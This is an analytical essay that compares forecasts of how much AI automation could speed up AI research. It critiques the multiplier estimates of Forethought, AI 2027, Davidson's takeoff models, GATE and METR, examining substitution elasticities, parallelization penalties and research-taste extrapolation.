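- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster, but the pace doesn't keep accelerating.

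For a milestone like ASARA, the limit might not change the multiplier much. If a lab could use only 10 times as many researchers, rather than 30 times as many, the factor for the number of researchers would fall from 2.8 to 2.0 and the total multiplier from 15 to 11. Ignoring the limit could cause a much larger error at later milestones. With 1,000 times as many researchers, a constant λ of 0.6 gives a factor of 7.9, but the factor would still be 2.0 if the lab could use only 10 times as many. Trammell treats greater intelligence as a separate source of progress, so a low limit on numbers would not rule out a large multiplier for an AI with much better research taste.

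Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents start duplicating work and how far better coordination tools delay that point. The period is fixed because a group that works for longer also runs into harder problems, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for a failure to work in parallel.

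Several studies with AI agents from late 2026 come close to this experiment. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a similar task, improving the training of a small language model called nanochat. Four agents working in parallel did no better than one on that task, but on a programming-contest problem, four agents raised the average best score by 21%. Extra agents therefore help much more on some tasks than on others, so a single λ for all of AI research may be too simple.

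*Agensh* (2026) tests much larger groups on reproducing existing software. Given six hours to rebuild the document converter pandoc, one agent produced a version that passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. A group of 128 agents had passed the 30% mark by the 30-minute checkpoint, while a group of 8 did so only by the 90-minute checkpoint. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies an exponent of about 0.4. This exponent is roughly comparable to λ, because rebuilding software takes little experiment compute, and it is lower than Forethought's 0.6. But the checkpoints are too far apart for a precise figure, and rebuilding a known program is easier to divide up than finding a new algorithm.

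Most of the other results are scores, which can't be converted into speeds. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites tests by Anthropic in which scores on 24-hour tasks rose with diminishing returns between 1 and 100 agents. It also reports that OpenAI used around ten thousand agents at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI didn't try the problem with just one agent, so the result doesn't show how much the number of agents helped. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula to the performance of research agents, but the formula has diminishing returns built in, so the fit isn't evidence for them.

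There is better evidence that organisation can raise the limit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. When the agents worked in teams, each agent added between the 10th and the 20th raised the score about twice as much as an added independent agent did. A λ estimated from independent agents would therefore be too low for a lab that organises its agents well, and the right value could change as coordination improves.

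## Deriving the speedup from the share of tasks automated

The calculations for ASARA start from an assumed amount of AI labour. Models based on the share of tasks automated also calculate that amount, so the speedup rises gradually as AI improves. Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any research field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

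### Why the last few tasks matter

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 100 equally important tasks, with one researcher on each. When AI takes over the first task, the researcher who did it can split their time among the other 99, which each gain about 1% more labour. When AI has taken over 98 tasks, 50 researchers work on each of the last two, and automating one of them doubles the labour on the other. Each task automated therefore increases the labour on the remaining tasks by a larger percentage than the one before.

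If AI does a share x of the tasks and only keeps pace with the people working on the rest, research labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x), as in Amdahl's law. But AI can usually do far more work on its tasks than people did, and how much this helps depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. Ignoring equipment and experiment compute, a standard formula for the total is

research labour = [x^(1 − ρ) × A^ρ + (1 − x)^(1 − ρ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ),

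where H is human labour, A is AI labour in the same units, and ρ is set by the elasticity of substitution as before. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of 0.67, which makes the limit with unlimited AI labour 1/(1 − x)^3.

The table shows how much research labour grows at this value of ρ. In the second column, AI only keeps pace with the people on the remaining tasks.

| Share automated | AI keeps pace | AI labour 100 times human labour | AI labour 10,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
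|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 28 | 58 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 73 | 620 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 101 | 8,500 | 1 million |
| 100% | – | 101 | 10,000 | No limit |

At 50% automation, 10,000 times as much AI labour as human labour is hardly better than 100 times as much, because the tasks still done by humans limit progress. Automating the last tasks helps most when a lab has more AI labour than it can fully use. Going from 90% to 99% raises research labour about 14-fold in the fourth column but only 1.4-fold in the third, where AI labour itself has become scarce.

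These figures assume that researchers move to the remaining tasks immediately and are equally good at all of them. If the people whose tasks AI took over left the lab instead, automating half the tasks could achieve at most a fourfold increase rather than an eightfold one. The figures also cover only labour, so a progress multiplier would be smaller.

### The Full Takeoff Model

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation behind Davidson's compute-centric framework. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labour, capital and AI labour across many tasks. At every step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which is

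software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

At each step, the effective compute of the training run determines which tasks AI can do. The model then calculates how much software, hardware and spending grow during that step. This growth gives the next training run more effective compute.

The full *Takeoff speeds report* sets milestones at 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI must be able to automate the tasks "readily", meaning that organisations could profitably adapt their work within a year. To automate a task, AI must be able to do it, and there must be enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would not count as automating that half if the world could run only one copy.

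Davidson estimates that training AI to do every cognitive task would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, and that 10^32 would be enough for 20% of tasks. The gap is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. His evidence for it is weak and points in different directions:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.
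- Data on brain size and IQ suggest that a brain ten times larger would be enough to cross it. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.
- If 20% of tasks need only training on short problems, while the rest need training on problems that take weeks or months, the gap could be more than five orders of magnitude.

The model also needs a curve for the tasks between and below these milestones. With a gap of 10,000, its code puts 50% automation at about 52 times the effective compute for 20%, and full automation at a further 190 times. One critic found that raising Davidson's compute estimate for full automation by a factor of 1,000, while leaving the estimate for 20% unchanged, makes the code treat the easiest tasks as easier to automate. As a result, 6% automation arrives about two and a half years earlier. Davidson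 assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential at 6% and start spending much more, so a higher estimate for the hardest tasks can bring forward the investment boom.

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different settings. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model's description gives a median of 3.6 years. Both medians are shorter than the five years he gets with his best-guess settings, partly because the simulations exclude large gaps that would imply AI had already automated a noticeable part of the economy. This reduces the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

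The model's results include how quickly software improves, but this is not the same as a progress multiplier. The median doubling time for software falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 0.2 years one year before it. Software is then improving about 14 times as fast, but some of the increase comes from more researchers and compute. To get a multiplier from the model, a forecaster would have to run it again from the same point with AI's contribution to research switched off.

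Davidson expects the first doubling of software after full automation to take a month or less, compared with about a year with human effort alone. This implies a speedup of at least 12, a minimum that falls between Forethought's 8 for ASARA and AI 2027's 25 for the SAR. But his milestone covers all cognitive tasks, so AI may have automated research some time before reaching it.

The speedup has a limit even if AI automates every cognitive task. In hardware research, machines and equipment perform a fixed share of the tasks, and Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without more equipment could speed up progress about 100-fold. In software research, the compute available for experiments limits the speedup in the same way.

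Some of the inputs to Davidson's model are now out of date. Davidson deliberately chose a cautious estimate for software progress, with efficiency doubling every two and a half years. Epoch AI's current best guess is tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model originally predicted fully capable AI in 2040, and that its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms.

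### The dispute over the parallelization penalty

The Full Takeoff Model raises a year's research output to the power of 0.7 before adding it to the total from earlier years, so ten times as much research in a year adds only about five times as much to the total. When Davidson tested which settings most affect takeoff speed, this exponent ranked third, after the compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap. The setting for how much the remaining human tasks slow research ranked sixth.

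One reviewer argued that the penalty should be much harsher. The reviewer thought Besiroglu's research on machine learning, which the model's website cites, supported an exponent between 0.02 and 0.13. The reviewer also expected a lot of duplicated work, because rival companies and countries pursue the same goals and inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much research counts as only 1.26 times as much. On the best-guess settings, this change delays full automation from 2040 to 2045.

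A commenter tried the same change and found a delay of two years with the model's aggressive settings and three years with their own preferred settings. The reviewer replied that this was to be expected, because the aggressive settings reach full automation in 2027, which leaves less time for the penalty to matter. The commenter added that competition, secrecy and uninformed investors are common in other research fields, so they don't show that AI needs an unusually large penalty. The reviewer partly accepted this but still expected more wasted investment in AI because of the hype around it.

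The delay is probably overstated, because the reviewer changed only the penalty. Matching past progress with an exponent of 0.1 would also require higher returns to research effort, which would offset part of the delay.

The commenter also objects that the model, like Forethought's main equation, discounts faster work as well as extra workers. If AI automates coding and every researcher works twice as fast, the model counts the doubling as a factor of 1.62. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor would be only 1.07.

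### Investment in GATE

Davidson makes rough assumptions about how fast spending will grow before and after investors recognise AI's potential. *GATE* (2025), the "Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model", calculates investment instead. In the model, a planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Investment in chips and in hardware and software research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and run more copies on each. This raises output, so the planner can invest more.

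GATE also lets users choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce permanently. In the earlier example, these two cases gave limits of eightfold and fourfold, respectively.

GATE caps total software gains at 10,000-fold by default (about 13 doublings), compared with 10^12 in the Full Takeoff Model (about 40 doublings). The cap mainly affects how long rapid progress can last, and has much less effect on the speedup when AI first automates research. GATE is designed to study the wider economy, so it is less useful than the other models for estimating a multiplier at a particular milestone.

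### METR's simpler model

METR's February 2026 model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR assumes that human tasks are a strict bottleneck and that AI always does its tasks quickly enough not to delay anyone, so automating a share f of research gives a labour uplift of 1/(1 − f). METR guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

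The pace of software progress is then

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β),

where L is human labour, C is compute and S is the level of software. The exponent α includes both the weight of labour and the penalty for parallel work, so it is lower than Forethought's labour exponent of the same name. METR's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. Forethought's equivalent figure for extra researchers, 0.3, is inside this range.

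The share automated follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it approaches 100%. METR chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because each further improvement in AI might plausibly automate a constant fraction of the work that remains. If E is effective compute and E₅₀ is the amount at which AI automates half of research, the curve can be written in terms of the labour uplift:

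1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (E / E₅₀)^v.

The exponent v determines how quickly the share of work automated rises as AI improves. METR's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The table below applies METR's ranges to several levels of automation. The progress multiplier is the labour uplift raised to the power of α.

| Share automated | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier | Effective compute relative to 50% automation |
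|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.03–1.11 | 0.01–0.2 times |
| 50% | 2 | 1.07–1.27 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.2–2.2 | 27–10,000 times |
| 99% | 100 | 1.6–5 | 1,000–240 million times |

Automating 99% of AI research therefore gives a progress multiplier of at most about 5, the value AI 2027 assigns to an AI that automates only coding. METR expects research output to be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, but that figure also includes growth in compute and staff, which a progress multiplier excludes. METR finds that compute growth contributes more than labour does.

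Some of METR's assumptions are deliberately conservative. AI never automates all the work, and no amount of AI labour on one task makes up for a shortage on another. The model also has no separate term for research taste, so it can't represent an AI that chooses much better experiments than people do. But METR assumes that more compute can always make up for limited labour, which makes progress faster than in the AI Futures Model.

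With these settings, the median forecast for 99% automation is 2032. The date moves back most if automation is slower or research gets harder more quickly. The weight of labour has little effect on the date, because labour and compute both grow quickly, but it accounts for the whole difference between a multiplier of 1.6 and one of 5 at 99% automation.

### The AI Futures Model's coding module

The AI Futures Model applies a similar method to coding only and handles research taste separately. It orders coding tasks by difficulty and gives each a threshold of effective compute that AI must reach before it can do the task. Past that threshold, each unit of compute provides some coding labour, and the amount keeps growing as AI improves. An AI that has just learned to fix a certain kind of bug might need a lot of compute to match one engineer, while a later AI could do the work of many engineers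 with the same amount.

For each task i, the labour available is

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ,

where Hᵢ is human labour, Cᵢ is the compute used to run AI on the task, and ηᵢ is how much labour AI provides per unit of compute. The model divides people and compute between tasks so as to get the most coding done. It then combines the tasks using the same kind of formula as Davidson, with ρ set to −2 by default, which makes a shortage on a few tasks much more costly. Suppose nine-tenths of the tasks have ten times their usual labour and the rest have only their usual amount. Total coding labour would be 3.0 times the usual amount in the AI Futures Model, compared with 6.8 times at Davidson's value.

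The share of tasks above their thresholds also follows a logistic curve, but by default this one levels off at 105% instead of 100%. The extra 5% has no literal meaning. It ensures that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of ability, which never happens on METR's curve. METR calls the number somewhat arbitrary, but AI Futures Project thinks it's unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks.

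The result is coding labour measured in parallel workers. In the December 2025 version, a coding uplift of 1.8 meant that having AI was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The model converts this into serial speed with an exponent of about 0.5, so the same uplift is equivalent to engineers working about 1.34 times as fast. It then combines coding labour with experiment compute to calculate how many experiments the lab can complete, and multiplies this by research taste.

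The maximum progress multiplier from coding alone is highly uncertain. With unlimited coding labour, the 90% interval for research speed is 2 to 201 times the usual pace.

### What each approach has to guess

All of these models replace a judgement about the multiplier with judgements about how difficult tasks are and how strongly the tasks not yet automated limit progress. The second judgement has a very large effect at high levels of automation. The table gives the largest possible labour uplift in three of the models if a lab had as much AI labour as it could use.

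| | METR | AI Futures Model | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | All AI research | Coding | All cognitive tasks in research |
| Value of ρ | No substitution | −2 | −0.5 |
| Limit at 50% automation | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Limit at 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Limit at 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The models also require an estimate of how much AI has already automated, which is hard to observe. Counting lines of code is a poor measure, because AI may write most of a lab's code while people still write the parts that matter most. METR suggests using controlled trials, surveys of lab employees and transcripts of people working with coding agents. But these methods measure uplift more directly than the share of tasks automated, and converting one into the other requires a value of ρ. In METR's model, a labour uplift of 1.6 implies that AI has automated 38% of tasks. With abundant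 AI labour, the same uplift would imply 27% at the AI Futures Model's value of ρ and 15% at Davidson's.

Better measurements of present-day uplift would therefore improve the starting point but would not settle how fast research would go near full automation. Suppose three forecasters use the same logistic curve and start from an uplift of 1.6, but each uses a different one of these values. At first, their uplifts grow at rates that differ by less than a fifth. When METR's value gives an uplift of 10, the AI Futures Model's gives 17 and Davidson's gives 45. METR also doubts that testing its model against earlier years would help, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

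## Settling on one value when the methods disagree

A simulation needs a single multiplier or probability distribution for each milestone, even when the methods give different estimates. For the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI 2027's forecast gets 417 from listing separate gains, 26 from the polls about compute and 24 from the interviews, and it uses 25. For ASARA, Forethought has four estimates between 10 and 28, but it uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is below all four estimates.

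### Why AI 2027 uses 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside the estimate of 417 because it "feels too high" and because they consider the other two methods more reliable. They also cite the surprising agreement between those two methods. Excluding the 417 makes a large difference, since the geometric mean of all three estimates is 64.

The reported 90% intervals do not help to decide which method to trust, because each reflects uncertainty about the guesses within a method, not the chance that the method is wrong. The value of 417 has the narrowest interval relative to its size, with a top about 15 times its bottom, compared with 17 times for the 26 and 22 times for the 24. A modeller who gave more weight to the narrower intervals would arrive at about 70.

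The listed gains overlap, which is a good reason to reject the 417, but the superhuman coder's (SC's) multiplier of 5 comes from the same method. No single method therefore produces the fivefold rise from the SC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). If a modeller cut the SC's multiplier to 2.6 to correct for a similar exaggeration, the rise to the SAR's 25 would be nearly tenfold.

### What the agreement between 26 and 24 is worth

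Two estimates support each other only to the extent that they could have disagreed. These two could not have disagreed about the talent factor of 2.5, because both take it from the same eight survey answers. Without that factor, they are 10.4 and 9.6. With a factor of 1.25, the bottom of Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval, they would be 13 and 12, and with a factor of 5, the top of the interval, they would be 52 and 48. The ratio between them is the same in each case, so their agreement is no evidence that 2.5 is right.

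Only the 10.4 figure includes a reduction for lost diversity. Without that reduction, the two methods give 21 and 10 for the same question, which are also the numbers Forethought lists for ASARA.

The close match between 26 and 24 also depends on judgement calls. Using Lifland's preferred figure of 10 for faster researchers, instead of 7, would raise the 26 to 37. The 24 would stay the same, because the interviewees had already taken into account that AI doesn't need to rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that each of them chose some of the forecast's parameters because they didn't have time for both to estimate every one. They describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, although both find the overall distributions plausible. Two complete sets of estimates would have shown how much the 25 depends on who chose the parameters.

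Even if the two methods were sound and independent, such a close match would be partly luck. Judging by their reported intervals, estimates this uncertain would fall within 8% of each other only about one time in 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland's surprise suggests that they didn't adjust the numbers to match, but the match is weak evidence that either number is accurate. Once both estimates include the reduction for diversity, they range from 12 to 26, or to 37 with Lifland's figure. Multipliers of 15 and 25 are both reasonable choices from that range.

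### Tracing the estimates to their sources

Forethought's list has the same problem, partly because some of it comes from AI 2027. The table shows who supplied both teams' estimates.

| Estimate | Milestone | Used by | Evidence | Main judgements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASARA | Forethought | Five interviewees, asked directly | Doubling to convert to software progress |
| 28 | ASARA | Forethought | The same five, asked about separate gains | Multiplying the gains, then doubling |
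| 24 | SAR | AI 2027 | The same five, asked directly | Doubling, and 2.5 for talent |
| 21 | ASARA | Forethought | AI 2027's polls about compute | 0.4 instead of 0.6, and 3 for extra workers |
| 26 | SAR | AI 2027 | The same polls | As for 21, plus 2.5 for talent and about 0.5 for diversity |
| 15 | ASARA | Forethought | None directly | Exponents of 0.5 and 0.6 |
| 5 | SC | Both | None directly | AI 2027's list of gains |
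| 417 | SAR | Both | None directly | AI 2027's longer list of gains |

Forethought includes the 5 and the 417 for comparison, although they belong to other milestones. It also lists the slow corporations argument as evidence for a "big multiplier" of unspecified size.

One commenter on Forethought's paper objected that half of the inputs to the speedup estimate come from asking five lab employees to guess. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, replied that estimating each parameter in several ways makes the result more robust. That is true only if the methods rely on different evidence. The 10 and the 28 come from the same conversations, so they are better treated as two very different estimates from one source. The people involved also overlap, since Davidson worked on Forethought's interviews too, and Lifland gave feedback on both the interviews and the later paper.

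Removing the duplicate estimate of 28 lowers the geometric mean of the four ASARA estimates only slightly, from 17 to 15. But a modeller who treated all four as independent would be too confident in either figure.

The 21 needs particular care because Forethought misdescribes the poll behind it. Forethought reports that researchers with a tenth of the compute expected to make "40% slower progress", which means going 0.6 times as fast. That matches the Slack median, but the 21 is AI 2027's 7 × 3, carried over unchanged, and it uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure of 0.4 times as fast. The same calculation with 0.6 would give about 42. In a footnote, Forethought notes only that Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation happens to cover exactly the ASARA definition, which doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

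### What a range of 2 to 32 asserts

Forethought gives the speedup a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, which assigns equal probability to equal ratios. The speedup therefore has a 25% chance of falling in each of the ranges 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16, and 16 to 32. The median is 8, the square root of 2 × 32. The mean is higher, about 10.8, because the upper part of the range covers much larger numbers.

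This distribution implies a 42% chance that the true multiplier is above 10, the lowest of the four ASARA estimates, and a 5% chance that it is above 28, the highest. It assigns zero probability to values below 2 or above 32. The direct answers in the interviews ranged from an overall speedup of 1.5, which corresponds to a software multiplier of 2, to an overall speedup of 20, which corresponds to 39. Zero probability above 32 is hard to justify when one of five interviewees gave a higher figure, although that answer may overstate the initial speedup. A lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 2 to 32 would have the same median and leave a 5% chance of a multiplier above 32.

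### Why Forethought goes below its estimates

Forethought says its methods may be too aggressive because less capable AI will already have sped up research and found the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. It then chooses to "err conservative", but doesn't say how much of the reduction is due to this argument.

The argument fits Forethought's baseline, the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. If the remaining improvements are harder to find, the same research labour produces slower progress than it would have then. With the median settings in Forethought's model, a 16-fold improvement in software halves the pace that a given amount of research input produces. Software that doubles every three months improves 16-fold in a year, so halving the estimate is about right if earlier AI has added roughly one extra year of software progress by the time ASARA arrives.

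The same argument would not justify lowering AI 2027's multiplier of 25, because Kokotajlo and Lifland account for a shortage of easy gains in the human-only time, not in the multiplier.

The argument puzzled a reader of Forethought's paper, because the paper's variant that simulates the gradual rise of AI help before ASARA produces a more dramatic acceleration. Davidson explained that he had also lowered the returns to software research (r) and the distance to the limits of software for the same reason. The variant removes those reductions, and he thought removing them had a bigger effect than simulating the earlier period. If the reductions were kept, the variant would produce a slower takeoff.

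One reason can justify all three adjustments without double counting. If the easy gains are gone, progress after automation can start more slowly, gain less from further effort and have less room to continue. But the variant that simulates this loss directly seems inconsistent. Forethought raises the median of r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the distance to the limits from 11 to 14 years of progress, but leaves the speedup range at 2 to 32. If the loss of easy gains was a reason to choose a median speedup as low as 8, that median should rise in this variant too.

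AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that its integrated model already includes most of the adjustments Forethought made to r ad hoc. The model starts before full automation and calculates how much progress AI has already caused. The modeller still has to estimate how quickly ideas become harder to find, but only once.

Forethought's caution also explains most of the difference between its multiplier of 8 and AI 2027's 25. The two teams draw similar conclusions from overlapping evidence, but Forethought then reduces its figure by about half. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors for talent (2.5) and diversity (about 0.5) together imply that a SAR is about 1.25 times as useful as ASARA. Multiplying the geometric mean of Forethought's estimates by 1.25 gives about 22 for a SAR, which is close to AI 2027's 25.

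### A single value or a range

AI 2027's simulation draws the human-only time for each step at random but keeps the multipliers fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the forecast's limitations and attribute it to a lack of time. The published ranges for calendar time therefore leave out the uncertainty in the SAR's multiplier, although both methods used to estimate it gave wide intervals.

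Replacing a fixed multiplier with a range around it widens the forecast and also raises the mean duration. Suppose a step would take people eight years without AI help, and the multiplier stays constant throughout. The step takes one year at a multiplier of 8, four years at 2 and three months at 32, so the low multiplier adds three years while the high one saves only nine months. With Forethought's distribution, the median duration is still one year, but the mean is about 35% longer.

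A modeller who uses ranges for several milestones also has to link the draws from them. Independent draws from wide ranges would sometimes give the SAR a lower multiplier than the SC, even though every SAR is also an SC. AI 2027 bases its values for later milestones on the SAR's 25, so a simulation that draws a lower value for the SAR should lower the later values too.

The commenter who objected to the interview guesses also worried that readers would mistake a formal simulation for evidence. Davidson replied to Forethought's critics that the simulation shows what his best guesses imply and lets other people substitute their own. Both points are fair. A range represents uncertainty better than a fixed number, but running thousands of simulations adds no information about the multiplier. AI Futures Project now varies the parameters behind the speedup instead of choosing the speedup itself,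 and acknowledges that only some of those parameters have empirical support.

### A checklist for judging the choice

Four questions catch most of the problems in a published multiplier:

- Do any of the estimates share a source? A factor that appears in two estimates should come out of both before anyone compares them, and several answers from the same group of people count as one source.
- Do the estimates describe the same milestone and the same starting point? In the discussion of Forethought's paper, Davidson used the talent factor of 2.5 to estimate the gain from improving median-level AI researchers to the level of the best. A commenter pointed out that 2.5 applies to a real company, which already employs some of the best researchers, and that he needed the full 6.25. Davidson corrected the calculation.
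- Does the number refer to software or to all AI progress, and to which period? Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, estimates that automating AI research would make software progress 3.3 times as fast and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast. This is not a lower estimate of ASARA's initial speedup. It describes the pace after automation if compute keeps growing but software progress doesn't keep accelerating.
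- Does each adjustment have a stated reason and a stated size? Kokotajlo and Lifland give both when they reduce the talent factor from 6.25 to 2.5, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result. Forethought gives a reason for going below its estimates but no size, so a reader who rejects the reason can't tell what the median would have been without it.

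## Assigning multipliers to AI above human ability

AI 2027's multiplier of 25 is based on surveys about companies full of people as good as their best employee. Respondents had worked with people that good, but no one has comparable experience with a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore set the SIAR's multiplier by measuring how much difference better researchers make within the human range and assuming that the pattern continues above it. The AI Futures Model extrapolates in the same way, but with a continuous curve instead of a separate value for each milestone.

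### How AI 2027 gets 250 and 2,000

The median answer in the talent survey was a 3.25-fold gap in research taste between a company's best and median staff. The SIAR is by definition two such gaps above the best, so Kokotajlo and Lifland square the figure and multiply it by the SAR's 25:

25 × 3.25² ≈ 264.

They treat 3.25² as 10, which gives 250.

For artificial superintelligence (ASI), they count in larger steps, each equal to the step from SAR to SIAR and therefore worth a factor of 10. They estimate that ASI is 1.25 of these steps above the SIAR. A bit less than one step accounts for ASI being far better than the best person in a whole field instead of one company, and about half a step accounts for extending that skill to every cognitive task. This raises the SIAR's multiplier by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to about 4,400. They then lower the factor from 18 to 8 by judgement, because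 they expect the returns to software research (r) to fall, which gives a final multiplier of 2,000.

This reduction doesn't fit their definitions, which account for diminishing returns in the human-only time, not in the multiplier. They also adjust that time, by counting 1.5 steps instead of 1.25, so a fall in r slows the forecast twice. A better reason for a lower multiplier is that the half step for other cognitive tasks may do little to speed up AI research. Without that half step, the factor would be 5.6 and ASI's multiplier about 1,400.

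The surveyed gap matters far more than this adjustment because the calculation uses the gap repeatedly. Before the reduction, ASI's multiplier grows as the gap raised to the power of 4.5.

| Gap between median and best | SIAR multiplier | ASI multiplier before the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 570 |
| 3.25 (research taste only) | 260 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 13,000 |
| 6.25 (all skills) | 980 | 95,000 |

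Eight friends' answers are unlikely to estimate the gap to within a factor of 2, so the 2,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 even if the method is sound.

### What the extrapolation assumes

Squaring the gap is correct only if the value of researchers' labour is lognormally distributed. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt this holds for the weakest staff, because companies don't hire below a certain standard. Salaries also suggest that the weakest researcher is closer to the median than the best one is. The SIAR calculation uses only the upper half of the distribution, where the assumption has a little support. A later survey of 12 people for the AI Futures Model implied that a standard deviation near the top of the range raises taste by about the same factor as one nearer the median.

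That evidence does not extend beyond the best living researchers. If the best researcher is one in 1,000, the same distribution would contain only about one SIAR in 10^20 people.

The extrapolation also assumes, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply to Amdahl's law, that a fixed supply of compute doesn't limit the benefit of choosing better experiments. They expect returns from everything else to diminish sharply because of limited hardware and waiting times, so the rise from 25 to 2,000 depends almost entirely on experiment selection.

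The multiplier depends on how a modeller measures taste. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research taste, Sherburn (2026) counts a researcher as having twice the taste if they reach the same result with half the experiment compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly describe a SIAR as needing a tenth of the resources for the same progress. A tenfold saving in compute speeds up research tenfold only if compute is the sole constraint. With Forethought's exponent of 0.5 on compute, it would speed up research 3.2 times, and the SIAR's multiplier would be 79 instead of 250. Compute may well be nearly the sole constraint once AI labour is abundant, but then the multiplier of 250 depends on a compute bottleneck that makes most other gains from automation small.

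### The argument for headroom

Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at selecting experiments. Their main evidence is how much people differ in this skill. They estimate that the median researcher at a frontier company is at least 3 times better at it than the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times better. The company's best researchers are about 3 times better again, while the average person could hardly do AI research at all. The differences don't shrink towards the top, as they would if the best researchers were close to a limit.

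Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how far the limit might be by analogy to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By the same reasoning, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. They speculate that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with about 10 times the taste of anyone alive, which is roughly the level of a SIAR. Beyond that, AI designers can vary a mind's size, architecture and way of learning far more than human biology does.

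Their lognormal assumption doesn't support the claim about a million Earths. If the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.25 times the taste of the median, the best of a billion drawn from the same distribution would have only about 3 times the taste of the best of the thousand. Finding someone 10 times better would take about 10^17 times as many researchers. The case for a SIAR therefore depends on a distribution with more extreme outliers than a lognormal one, or on minds unlike human ones.

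*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives a fuller argument for the second possibility. It estimates that the very best researchers have perhaps 10 times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although both groups have almost the same brain size, experience and genes. If such small differences matter this much, minds that differ from human brains by up to a thousandfold in size or experience should include some that are much better. It would be surprising if they were only 10 times better, because evolution has tried only a tiny part of this range. A reply to the post suggests that AI might get there if developers trained it to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which is far more feedback than any person receives. They could then run only the experiments that seemed worth the compute.

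These arguments make it likely that the limit is above the human range, but they provide little evidence of how far above. The gap between researchers may itself be exaggerated if some of it reflects luck, seniority or access to compute. Lindy's law works best when we encounter something at an arbitrary point in its life, and we have no similar reason to think human ability is at an arbitrary point between zero and the maximum. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the analogy highly speculative. The only claim they make with any confidence is that the limit probably isn't exactly at the level of the best living researchers.

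### Where the multiplier could level off

In the AI 2027 scenario, the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it must level off somewhere, but they put little effort into estimating where, because the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000.

The definition stops working at values this high, because the multiplier is infinite for any discovery that people would never make without AI. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland think that Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history, could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They don't know how to handle this problem, but they suggest reading 1,000,000 as a loose average of fields where the multiplier is 1,000 and fields where it is infinite.

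An ordinary average of these values would be infinite. Averaging AI's time as a share of human time would give 1,000,000 only if people could not make 99.9% of the discoveries. The forecast has a related problem, because human-only time would also be infinite for those discoveries. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the step from SIAR to ASI already extends to a million years of human work, although they consider that figure too high.

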